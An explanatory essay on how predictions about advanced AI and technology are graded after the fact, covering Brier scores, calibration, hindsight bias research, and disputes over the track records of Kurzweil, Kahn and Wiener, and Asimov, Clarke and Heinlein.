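# How predictions about advanced AI are judged in hindsight: track records, selective memory and base rates

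## What is needed to judge a prediction after the fact

People make conflicting predictions about when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human experts, how fast it will improve after that, and how much harm it may do. Many of these predictions are about the future and can't be checked yet, so readers who have to decide now whom to believe often rely on reports that a forecaster was right about AI before.

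Successful predictions show rather little on their own. How much they show depends on what else the forecaster predicted and how firmly, how likely the successful predictions were to come true anyway, and who decided that they had come true.

### Forecasts, scenarios and rates

A forecast is a claim about the future that can later turn out true or false, or a probability attached to such a claim. "AI will transform medicine" hardly qualifies, since no particular event would settle it. A question from the prediction site Manifold Markets does qualify, because it has an event, a threshold and a date: whether AI would get at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 (mentioned in Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*).

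Resolving a forecast means using stated criteria to decide whether it came true. The grader is the person or program that resolves the forecast and calculates its score. Graders make mistakes. Paleka and colleagues cite mistaken or disputed resolutions on Polymarket, where people bet real money, and an error rate of 1 to 5% when a program with web search resolved machine-written questions.

A scenario is a connected story of how events may unfold, and its author may hold some of its many claims firmly and others hardly at all. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, is awkward to grade because it contains both scenarios and forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that Kahn and Wiener built much of the book around "surprise-free" projections. They warned that such a projection could be more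 likely than any alternative and still have a probability well below 1%, so it would be unfair to mark one as a failed forecast when history took another course. But the book also lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by the year 2000, and a grader can mark those.

The hit rate is the share of resolved forecasts that came true. A later panel of experts judged that about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 had. The denominator is every forecast made, including the misses and the forgotten ones, which here means all 100. A reader who hears only about hits such as lasers, business computers and satellite broadcasts to the home will overrate Kahn and Wiener, which is selective credit. Selective blame is the opposite error, underrating them after hearing only about misses such as human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

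Muehlhauser finds it hard to tell whether 45% is good, because many of the items were vague and nobody had polled experts in the 1960s on how likely each innovation was. Such a poll would have helped to set a chance rate, meaning the probability that a claim comes true when someone with no special insight makes it. Experts would set a stricter standard than uninformed guessers, but either would be better than nothing. A 45% hit rate would be extraordinary for claims with a chance rate of 5%, but worse than guessing for claims with a chance rate of 60%. Someone with no insight into earthquakes could predict every January that none above magnitude 9.3 will strike that year, and expect to be right almost every time.

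Writers use "base rate" for two different things, and the earthquake case illustrates both. One is how often an event happens, and giant earthquakes almost never happen. The other is how often predictions of a given kind come true, which is almost always for predictions that there will be no giant earthquake. Arguments about track records mostly require the second rate, such as how often technology forecasts that look thirty years ahead have come true.

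### Scoring a stated probability

A hit rate leaves out how sure the forecaster was. Suppose two people back the same ten claims about AI, and six come true. One gave each claim a 90% chance and the other gave each a 60% chance. Both have a hit rate of 60%.

The usual way to tell them apart is the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between each claim's stated probability and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is zero.

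For the person who said 90%, each of the six hits adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the four misses adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The sum is 3.30, so the average over ten predictions, which is the score, is 0.33. For the person who said 60%, each hit adds 0.16 and each miss adds 0.36, so the sum is 2.40 and the score is 0.24. Someone who knew nothing and wrote 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the confident forecaster did worse than someone who knew nothing, and the cautious one did barely better.

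Kahn and Wiener score badly on the same calculation. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list, and Muehlhauser argues from a second, "less likely" list in the book that they must have given each of the hundred items on the first list a probability above 83%. If they had said 83% every time and 45% came true, their Brier score would be about 0.39. This score depends on Muehlhauser's reading of their words, since they gave no probability for any single item.

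Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives claims a 70% chance, about 70% of them come true. In the example of the ten claims, the person who said 60% is perfectly calibrated, yet has told us nothing about which six would succeed. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a papal election in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five wins, a rate of 20% rather than the stated 10%, so the second forecaster is less well calibrated, though the forecast was plainly more useful. The second forecaster does get the better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better.

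The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs. He noted that forecasters who put down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, soon learn that this leads to worse scores. His formula counts the gap between forecast and outcome once for rain and once for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2, double those in common use now. He worked through ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. On the modern scale, the forecaster scored just under 0.10. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and even that would have required knowing in advance how often it would rain. The difference between the two scores is a fair measure of what the forecaster knew beyond the base rate of rain.

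That comparison with the base rate is easy to forget when somebody quotes only a Brier score. If an event happens with frequency *b*, a forecaster who always says *b* can expect a score of *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.25 for events with even odds and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty, so a person who forecasts mostly long shots can get an impressive-looking score without doing better than the base rate. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who is flawless on the rare events and no better than the base rate on the even ones scores 0.125 overall. Another who is no better than the base rate on the rare events but scores 0.15 on the even ones gets about 0.10 overall and appears to be the better forecaster. Two people's scores on AI predictions therefore can't be used to rank them unless both answered the same questions or a grader allows for how hard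 each set was.

### Judging with the outcome in hand

Judging a prediction after the fact requires knowing what probability the forecaster gave and how likely the event looked to others before the outcome. People are bad at reconstructing either. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes a common illusion in which people who know how something turned out think it was easier to predict than it seemed at the time. The paper identifies three beliefs in this illusion: "I said it would happen", which is an error of memory; "it had to happen", which is a judgement about the world; and "I knew it would happen", which is a judgement about oneself.

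*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports the classic experiments. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the war ended, with a different ending for each group, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

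In one run, students who had not read an ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. A Gurkha victory, which never happened, rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who had read that it did. Fischhoff used four events in six runs, and in all 24 comparisons students who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The increase was larger for endings that had seemed less likely beforehand, so someone who correctly predicts an unlikely event may get too little credit.

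The ending students read also changed which facts they considered important. Those who read that the British won rated the line about British officers learning caution "only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 on a seven-point relevance scale, while those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.11.

Raising an estimate after the event need not be a mistake. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls, from which someone has drawn two of each. If the next ball is blue, it is right to think blue somewhat more likely than before. The students may likewise have learned something about colonial wars, but Fischhoff's second and third experiments make that a weak defence. He told new students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher than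 those of students who did not know it. When he asked others to guess what students ignorant of the ending had answered, the difference was 8.7 points. Whatever they had learned, they could not set it aside when the task required it. Roese and Vohs similarly consider knowledge from hindsight useful in making today's plans but misleading in judging the skill of someone who did not have it.

A reader who judges today how hard an old AI forecast was to make is in the same position as the students in that third experiment. The event now seems to have been likely all along, so the reader overestimates the chance rate and the forecast looks easier than it was.

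Forecasters tend to misremember their own predictions in their own favour. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students for the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall those numbers. About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is not clearly different from chance. Students believed that one in ten of the events they had originally given no chance had occurred, but in their recollections such surprises had nearly disappeared. The CIA's Center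 for the Study of Intelligence, which retells the study for people who assess intelligence analysts, remarks that analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events.

A forecaster's own account may make their record look better than it was, while a stranger may think the predictions were easier than they were. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

The size of hindsight bias is less certain than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. A 2021 study with 890 participants found the bias in the version where people try to ignore the outcome, but the atlas lists the other two attempts, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. By 2012, Roese and Vohs had counted more than 800 papers on the bias, with evidence of it in medical diagnosis, auditing,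 law and politics. This is good reason to expect the bias among people who judge AI forecasts, though it doesn't suggest that the effect there would be 10.8 points.

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. For AI forecasts, that means going back to dated records of what the forecaster said and to what other informed people wrote about the same question at the time.

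Even with the documents, a record can go wrong at four points:

1. The forecaster may never have written the claim down in a form that anyone can check, which is the gap that registries (public, dated stores of forecasts with fixed wording and criteria) exist to fill.
2. People may remember the hits and forget the misses, and then give selective credit without meaning to.
3. Some of the forecasts may not have come due, a condition known as censoring, and the ones that have may be a poor sample of the whole.
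4. The grader may read a vague claim too kindly or too harshly, or may count hits without asking how many a person with no insight would have had.

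## How old predictions are turned into grades

To calculate a hit rate from old books, someone has to choose the forecasters, pull separate claims out of the prose, give each claim a date and decide which ones came true. They may also allow for how hard the claims were. Sensible people make these choices differently, and the resulting percentage can vary widely. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has put his own accuracy at 94% on one count and 86% on another. Outside graders, working from overlapping lists of his predictions, have arrived at 42%, 30% and 7%.

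### Whose predictions to grade

The economist Tyler Cowen asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and warned against looking only at those who became famous for getting big things right. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A very poor record for long-range prediction would have weakened that argument. In 2022 he had a small group called Arb Research grade predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

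Karnofsky says in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for having been right. He vaguely remembered that three science fiction writers are called the "Big Three", searched for the phrase and took the names that came up. He glanced at a few articles about their predictions before choosing them, but says he did not try and discard any other group. Arb ignored their novels and stories, so it graded them on something they were not known for.

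Dan Luu, an engineer, published a study of futurists in the same year and later graded the AI critic Ed Zitron. For the study, he started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. That also keeps the grader from picking favourites, but it produces a different sample. People tend to get onto such a list by selling bold visions of the future, and bold predictions are less likely to come true. Luu then added a few people with better records, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who was right about 50% of the time, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning 23 bets out of 23. Luu chose these names from memory and acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. His low figures for the futurists are therefore better evidence than the gap between them and the people he added.

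### From prose to a list of claims

Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and searched them for predictions by matching text patterns and by hand. Each row of Arb's published spreadsheets lists one claim's exact wording, the year the author made it, the target year, grades for correctness and difficulty, and notes on how the grader decided. The job took about eight weeks.

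Graders first have to agree on where one claim stops and the next begins. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong organised an outside assessment of the same predictions, he worked with 172. In the discussion under *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), one of his volunteers complained about a passage on roads. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, and wondered why Kurzweil should get a point for the second. If the passage were graded as a single claim, he would score zero out of one instead of one out of two.

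Splitting a prediction into separate claims can also hurt a forecaster. Another reader pointed out that if three claims depend on a fourth and the fourth fails, a grader may record four misses where the forecaster sees one mistake. The same problem arises when claims look independent but share a cause. Somebody could predict continued growth in computing power once, or separately for laptops, supercomputers and particular programs, and these predictions would probably succeed or fail together.

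Automated grading does not settle how predictions should be counted and scored. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer asked two OpenAI models, both now well behind the best, to extract and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 claims in the same article, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable, and the newer o1 found between 12 and 17. In a typical run, the model's 15 claims matched 10 of Arb's 14, because it split some of Arb's claims and merged or skipped others. It gave the same score as Arb on seven of those ten. Spicer had already adjusted the instructions to bring the model's harsher scores closer to Arb's, so this agreement is not independent support for Arb's grades.

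Some passages leave it unclear whether the author predicted anything. John Rennie gives an example in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, published in IEEE Spectrum. Kurzweil suggests in one book that a new class of drugs will help to reduce cancer. In a playful chapter later discussed by Rennie, an imaginary interviewer from the future tells Kurzweil that he understated it, because such drugs have eliminated most cancers as major killers. Kurzweil answers that he hadn't been willing to predict that. If the drugs had done so well, his admirers could have quoted the interviewer. They have not, so he can point to his own reply.

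### Putting dates on them

Most of the predictions Arb found had no clear date. Arb generally assigned these the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. If a writer's dated claims looked 50 years ahead on average, an undated claim from 1960 would get a deadline of 2010. If the event happened in 2012, the claim would be graded as wrong, even though the writer never set that deadline. Grading only dated claims avoids this problem but excludes most of the predictions.

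Kurzweil dated his predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which has chapters for 2009, 2019 and so on through the coming century. He answers strict graders by saying that he meant decades, not particular years. He applies this standard in his own tally, which counts as "essentially correct" 13 predictions that he expected to come true within a few years of 2009.

Most of Kurzweil's predictions describe technologies that stay in use once they arrive, so a later deadline can hardly lower his score. It would also raise the score of almost anyone who had predicted the same things, with or without insight. Some slack is reasonable, because a forecaster who is two years early has seen something that most people missed, but a reader who gives Kurzweil an extra decade also has to raise the share of predictions expected to come true by chance. Rennie adds that Kurzweil himself blames bad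 timing for the failure of many technology businesses, and a business that relied on the dates in his book could have failed while waiting.

In 2020, Armstrong faced the same question when he returned to the book to grade its predictions for 2019. He told his assessors that a prediction of a major pandemic "in 2018" should count as false or weakly false, but one "around 2018" as true or weakly true. He also told them to ignore the effects of COVID-19. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, which was false in 2019 and arguably true a few months later, for reasons that had little to do with his theory of technological progress. Armstrong has suggested grading the same list again in 2029, to test whether Kurzweil is ten years early, and in 2039, in case things take twice as long as he expects. This handles the decades defence better than arguing over it,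 because it sets the new deadlines before anyone knows the result.

### What counts as having come true

Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 after Michael Anissimov, a blogger who seems to admire him, listed seven that looked wrong. Kurzweil objected that it was unfair to single out seven from so many, and he was right that the total matters. He then graded the whole set himself: 89 were entirely correct, 13 essentially correct, 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 just wrong. The first two groups add up to 102 of 108, or 94%. Counting only the entirely correct predictions gives 82%. In a later count of predictions he had made since the 1990s, he scored 127 of 147.

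Rennie examines several claims that Kurzweil defended, including his prediction that by 2009 computer displays built into eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes. Kurzweil counted it as correct because some such systems existed and he had never said they would be common. Luu counts it as a miss. Pilots were using head-mounted displays in 1999, so on Kurzweil's reading the prediction was already true when he made it.

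One way to check a generous reading of a prediction is to ask whether, on that reading, the prediction was already true when it was made. Rennie applies this check to Kurzweil's claim at a 2005 conference that "by 2010 computers will disappear", because they would be small enough to embed in clothes and surroundings. The claim could be counted as true because smartphones had taken over many of the jobs of computers by 2010. But BlackBerrys and Palm phones had already been on sale for years in 2005, and much of the audience probably had one in a pocket. On that reading, the claim was already true when Kurzweil made it, so it predicted little.

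Other disagreements are about facts. Kurzweil maintained that three-dimensional chips were in common use by 2009, and that many if not most new semiconductors were three-dimensional. Rennie cites a 2008 market survey that projected such chips would make up about 25% of the memory market by 2015 and only about 6% of the rest. Those shares are too small to fit Kurzweil's claim, even on a generous reading of "common".

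Armstrong first graded ten randomly chosen predictions from the 172 himself, and found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one that he couldn't classify. He then recruited nine volunteers so that the result wouldn't depend on one person's reading. They rated predictions as 1 (true), 2 (weakly true), 3 (cannot decide), 4 (weakly false) or 5 (false). Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. Weighting each assessor equally, instead of each rating, made little difference.

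A separate group of volunteers, from a site called Youtopia where people earned points for good deeds, graded much more harshly, rating 30% of the predictions true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Neither group had an obvious reason to favour or oppose Kurzweil, yet their shares of true or weakly true ratings for the same book differed by 12 points.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil could not claim to be right more than half the time, but that even 30% was far above chance and made him an acceptable forecaster who was poor at assessing his own record. When a reader asked what the chance rate was, the reply was that this was a subjective impression and that there was no decent way to establish a base rate for such varied claims. The finding that Kurzweil beat chance therefore rests on an impression that his predictions were quite specific. This doesn't affect the finding about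 his self-assessment, which requires only a comparison with his own numbers.

### The predictions for 2019

The 2020 exercise was larger and the results were worse. Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements and asked for help on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI. Of the 46 volunteers with working email addresses, 34 sent back grades and 24 graded the complete list. Each volunteer received the statements in a random order and was asked to start at the top and try at least ten. They were told to use their intuitive reading where Kurzweil's wording was ambiguous, and to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would count as true.

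Of the 3,078 ratings, about 12% were true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false (the total is 101% because of rounding). Unfavourable ratings therefore outnumbered favourable ones by almost three to one, as Karnofsky points out. The two had been nearly even among Armstrong's own volunteers for 2009.

The assessors often disagreed. Armstrong measured this with the standard deviation of the ratings for each statement, which would be 0 if everybody chose the same number and 2 if half said "true" and half said "false". It averaged 0.97, or about one step on the five-point scale, and reached 1.7 for the most disputed statement. The assessors were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false. Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality repeatedly did badly. Many assessors were undecided about a statement that scientists would fully recognise that the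 brain has many specialised regions, perhaps because scientists had long known this.

The 12% is the share of individual ratings that were "true", and does not directly measure how many of the 105 predictions came true. Luu instead averaged the raw ratings for each prediction. Only three predictions had an average that rounds to "true", so he puts the accuracy nearer 3%. He calls the 12% meaningless because volunteers could choose which statements to grade.

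Luu has a point about what the number means, but the rest of his objection is too strong. The 34 volunteers gave about 86% of the possible ratings, and Armstrong found that leaving out the four people who had skipped around didn't change the results to two significant figures. Averaging also has a bias, because one or two dissenters are enough to pull a prediction away from either end of the scale. Luu's method lowers the share of plainly false predictions as well as the share of true ones, from 52% of ratings to 32 of the 105 predictions (30%), though Kurzweil's list for 2019 did badly by either method. Luu presents the drop in the true share as a correction to Kurzweil's score and doesn't dwell on the drop in the false share.

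Luu's criticism fits the 2009 exercise better. He counted 506 ratings there, spread unevenly over the predictions. Three people grading every prediction would have produced about as many.

Luu's own figure of 7% for Kurzweil comes from 4 hits among the 59 predictions he was willing to rate. He used a Wikipedia list that Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86%. Luu graded the predictions as written, so if Kurzweil joined two claims with "and", both had to be true. For example, Kurzweil predicted that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marks this wrong because of the genetic algorithms, though neural networks were in wide use by then and a grader who split the sentence would have given Kurzweil half credit. Anyone consulting Kurzweil's record because of his views on AI would probably want to know that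 he was right about neural networks.

Luu isn't always literal either. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second. Luu grants that this was technically true but leaves it out because, in Luu's view, peak speed is a silly way to measure a computer. Including it would raise Kurzweil's score only to 5 out of 60. Still, even a strict grader uses discretion, and readers need to see the individual grades to know where it was used.

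### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Arb's graders gave each claim 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. Others have since used the same rubric to grade a scenario of AI progress written in 2021. Arb's graders also sorted the claims by whether they concerned technology alone, its interaction with the economy or its interaction with culture, and dropped those that had no bearing on technology. They rated each claim's difficulty from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the claim was already common knowledge, a 2 that experts agreed on it, a 3 that it was speculative but in line with a trend, a 4 that it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and a 5 that it was "prescient", with no trend to support it.

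Karnofsky reports results for claims that looked at least 30 years ahead. His hit rates leave out claims that scored 1, while the fourth column below counts them all as misses. "Difficult" means a difficulty of 4 or 5, and the last two columns again leave out claims that scored 1.

| Writer | Right / wrong / ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | If every ambiguous claim or near miss is a miss | Technology only | Difficult claims |
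|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 / 14 | 44% | 35% | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 / 48 | 47% | 40% | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 / 7 | 32% | 28% | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964, Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in the works, and that people would study documents and read passages from books on a phone's screen. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two off the ground. Clarke had a similar hit rate, but many of his correct predictions were that progress would be fairly dull, and Karnofsky gives him less credit for those. Clarke did foresee in 1964 that satellites would let people do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London.

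Heinlein's record looks bad however it is graded. Some of his correct predictions were that impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen. Karnofsky was pleased to find him predicting that we would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, but then found another text in which Heinlein predicted that colds, cancer and tooth decay would all be conquered. A writer who predicts both outcomes is sure to get one right, and a collection that covers only a third of his nonfiction may include only one of the two predictions.

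Karnofsky thinks the record looks "fine" overall. The three wrote casually, without stating probabilities or giving much reasoning, and still got a fair share of non-obvious claims right over 30 to 50 years or more. He compares their predictions with recent forecasts of transformative AI, which draw on surveys of researchers, long reports and training in calibration. Even if the recent forecasts are no better than Asimov's or Heinlein's, he thinks they are good enough to justify taking the idea of a most important century seriously.

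He says he has no benchmark for "fine" and links to the full lists so that others can disagree. He also chose not to have Arb record how confident the writers had been, since he cared more about whether their unobvious claims came true than about whether they knew their own limits. That rules out a Brier score, which Spicer agrees would be inappropriate for material like this. It also means that the exercise can't show whether people should have believed Asimov, Clarke or Heinlein at the time. It can support only the claim that thoughtful amateurs sometimes get surprising things right decades ahead, which is a rather modest answer to people who think long-range prediction is hopeless.

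### Luu's objections

None of the futurists on Luu's list did anywhere near as well. Patrick Dixon, a business speaker, got 10% for his 1998 book *Futurewise*. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% for the part of *Visions* (1997) that Luu read. Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, who wrote the bestsellers *Future Shock* and *Megatrends*, were mostly too vague to score. Luu found only a few predictions by three others that he could judge, and no notable hits among them.

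Luu argues that Karnofsky reached a kinder verdict by rounding up, and that near misses should stay in the denominator as misses. The table shows that this could lower Asimov's score by up to nine points. Some of the 14 claims in Asimov's middle group were ambiguous rather than near misses, though, and Luu would leave those out as well. He also complains that Arb's graders gave full marks to statements that could not have turned out false, including a claim that something "may well" happen and a string of questions about computers in professional sport.

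In one disputed passage, Asimov wrote that the consequences of waste and pollution would become more apparent and unbearable with time, and that attempts to deal with them would become more strenuous. He hoped that by 2019 technology would provide tools to help reverse the damage. Arb's graders scored the passage as unambiguously right, which is understandable because concern about the environment and efforts to protect it did grow. Luu would not grade it, because it only says that a trend already under way will get somewhat bigger. Another grader might take "unbearable" literally and mark the claim wrong.

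If the pollution prediction is one of Asimov's 23 hits, his hit rate is 44% with Arb's grade, 43% if the prediction is dropped and 42% if it counts as a miss. These differences are too small to justify changing anyone's view of Asimov. But Luu says he would decline to rate many of the claims Arb marked as right. If ten of the 23 were dropped, Asimov would have 13 hits out of 42, or 31%, which is about the same as Heinlein's rate. Luu seems to be right about the pollution passage, since it is hard to describe a plausible 2019 in which a sympathetic reader would have said the prediction had failed.

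The objection matters more for the conclusions Karnofsky draws from the numbers than for the numbers themselves. Arb noted that the predictions were usually very vague and that almost none named a year, a technology and a measurable threshold. Forecasts of transformative AI often include dates and probabilities. A hit rate of nearly half on vague claims is no reason to expect the same on precise ones, and Luu thinks Karnofsky implicitly uses the first to support the second. Karnofsky would presumably reply that far more work has gone into the modern forecasts. That may be true, but Arb's data can't show how much the extra work improves them.

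Luu concedes that Arb checked its graders' work and offered critics $5 for every cell they got it to correct, a safeguard that Armstrong's exercises did not have. He also accepts that the three novelists still score significantly higher than his futurists when near misses count as misses, though he doesn't work out how his other corrections would affect the novelists' scores.

### How a panel can vote down a hit

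Kahn and Wiener's 45% hit rate for *The Year 2000* also depends on how experts' ratings were combined. According to Muehlhauser, Richard Albright had eight experts from different scientific fields rate the hundred innovations independently in 2002. They could choose "Bingo" (1) for a truly remarkable prediction that had materialised, "Okay" (2) for a good one that had materialised, "Not Yet" (3), "Oops" (4) or "What?" (5), as in "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

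This scale mixes whether something happened with how remarkable it was to predict it. If seven of the experts say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet", the average is 2.125, so the prediction fails even though seven out of eight agree that it came true. If four say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2, and the prediction passes with the experts evenly split. An unexciting innovation needed near-unanimity to pass, so the 45% may well be lower than a simple majority vote would have given. Muehlhauser mentions in a note that, strictly speaking, one shouldn't average categories like these, though he doubts that doing so changed the overall picture much.

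The experts differed greatly in how many of the hundred predictions they thought had come true. They agreed most about plainly worded items such as direct satellite broadcasts to the home, and least about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Karnofsky accepts that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, but he also sees their result as part of a pattern in which people get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right and undercut that record by sounding certain. Two other studies he mentions, which he knew only from their abstracts, weaken the case for this pattern because their overall rates were 76% and 37%. Even the rates that agree come from different kinds of claims judged under different rules.

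### Easy and hard claims in one percentage

The hit rate for a list of easy and hard claims is a weighted average. If a share *s* of the claims is easy, and easy claims come true at a rate *e* and hard ones at a rate *h*, the overall rate is *se* + (1 − *s*)*h*. A forecaster can raise it by knowing more, which increases *e* or *h*, or by making more easy claims, which increases *s*. Readers can't tell from the overall rate alone which of these happened.

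Caplan's record of 23 wins in 23 bets is an extreme case. He offered 100-to-1 odds on one of them, and Luu attributes the rest largely to Caplan's habit of waiting for someone to say something rash and then betting against it. This takes good judgement, and Luu would regard Caplan's side of a bet as useful information. But a person who bets this way will never predict a great change early, so Caplan's record doesn't make him a better guide to unprecedented technology than Asimov.

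Boldness excuses a forecaster's low hit rate only if some of his hits are bold too. People often make this excuse for Kurzweil, but Luu found that his hits were mostly dull. For example, he predicted that there would be no global economic collapse by 2019 and that cochlear implants would be in wide use, when their number had been growing slowly and steadily since before he wrote. If a forecaster is right only about easy claims, his hard claims give no additional reason to believe him about hard things.

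Arb's difficulty grades allow the three novelists' averages to be split by difficulty. Without the difficult claims, Karnofsky's totals give Asimov 13 hits among 31 claims and Heinlein 18 among 43, or 42% for each. The whole difference between Asimov, who impressed Karnofsky, and Heinlein, whom he calls unserious, therefore comes from the difficult claims, where Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein 1 of 17. If Heinlein had made only the easier claims, his overall rate would have been ten points higher.

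The same subtraction shows that Asimov did slightly better on difficult claims than on easier ones, and that Clarke did clearly better on them, with 58% against 45%. Difficult claims should come true less often. The samples are small, so this could be luck, but hindsight may also have affected the difficulty grades. The graders assigned them decades later, when they could know the outcomes, and people use "prescient" for predictions that came true. A wild claim that succeeded may have earned a 5 where an equally wild failure got a 3. Hindsight bias can also have the opposite effect, by making a success look easy. Grades could also change after they were assigned. One of Clarke's satellite predictions met Karnofsky's strictest standard when he drafted his essay, but Arb then lowered its difficulty to 3, which Karnofsky thought was a mistake.

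It would help to have a record of how hard the claims looked at the time. In the discussion of Armstrong's first assessment, a reader recalled buying *The Age of Spiritual Machines* when it came out, while still in high school, and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. The reader thought the book might still be at home and promised to look. One teenager's notes would be a weak baseline, but they would at least have been made before anyone knew the outcomes.

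## What happens when hits are remembered and misses are not

Arb, Armstrong and Luu at least started from long lists of a person's predictions. Most people with an opinion about a forecaster have never seen such a list. They know one or two of the predictions, usually because those came true.

### How one hit makes a reputation

After a surprising event, journalists look for people who predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, note that public discussion of forecasts typically concentrates on extreme events. They collected headlines from the years after the financial crisis of 2007–08, including the Guardian's "He told us so" from 2009. In 2010 Bloomberg reported that experts who had predicted the crisis now saw a recovery. In 2011 the New York Times ran a story about "a seer on banks" who was causing a furor over bonds. Being right about banks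 had drawn attention to this person's views on bonds, whether or not the two subjects require the same knowledge.

When a predicted crash doesn't happen, no such articles appear, because there is no particular day on which it didn't happen. Even an honest forecaster may forget the prediction or remember it as more cautious than it was, like the students who misremembered their forecasts of Nixon's trips. The forecaster may also reinterpret it, as Kurzweil did when he said he had meant decades.

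An octopus called Paul picked the winners of eight football matches in a row at the 2010 World Cup. In *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus*, the journalist Dan Gardner writes that a human pundit with the same record would have had book deals and lucrative speaking engagements. Only "the occasional oddball" would have suggested that the pundit was just lucky, although thousands of pundits had made predictions and a few were likely to finish with perfect records.

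Lucky forecasters can fool themselves as well. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes research in which people predicted random events. Luckier participants tended to attribute their results to skill, and the more successes they had, the riskier their next bets were. They also believed they could tell others how to repeat their success.

Fame seems to be a poor guide to forecasting skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts' probability forecasts on American and world affairs, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Lerch and colleagues report his finding that experts who received more media attention tended to make less accurate predictions. Experts who "know one big thing" tended to make overly extreme predictions, and those who "know many little things" tended to beat them. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Experts are Almost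 Always Wrong* quotes Tetlock describing the better forecasters as "rather diffident about their own forecasting prowess", which may make them less appealing as television guests.

This is a correlation among experts on politics, and it leaves open whether the press seeks out bold people or attention makes people bolder. It is a good reason not to treat press invitations as evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't show that any particular well-known AI forecaster is bad.

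### Lists that contain only failures

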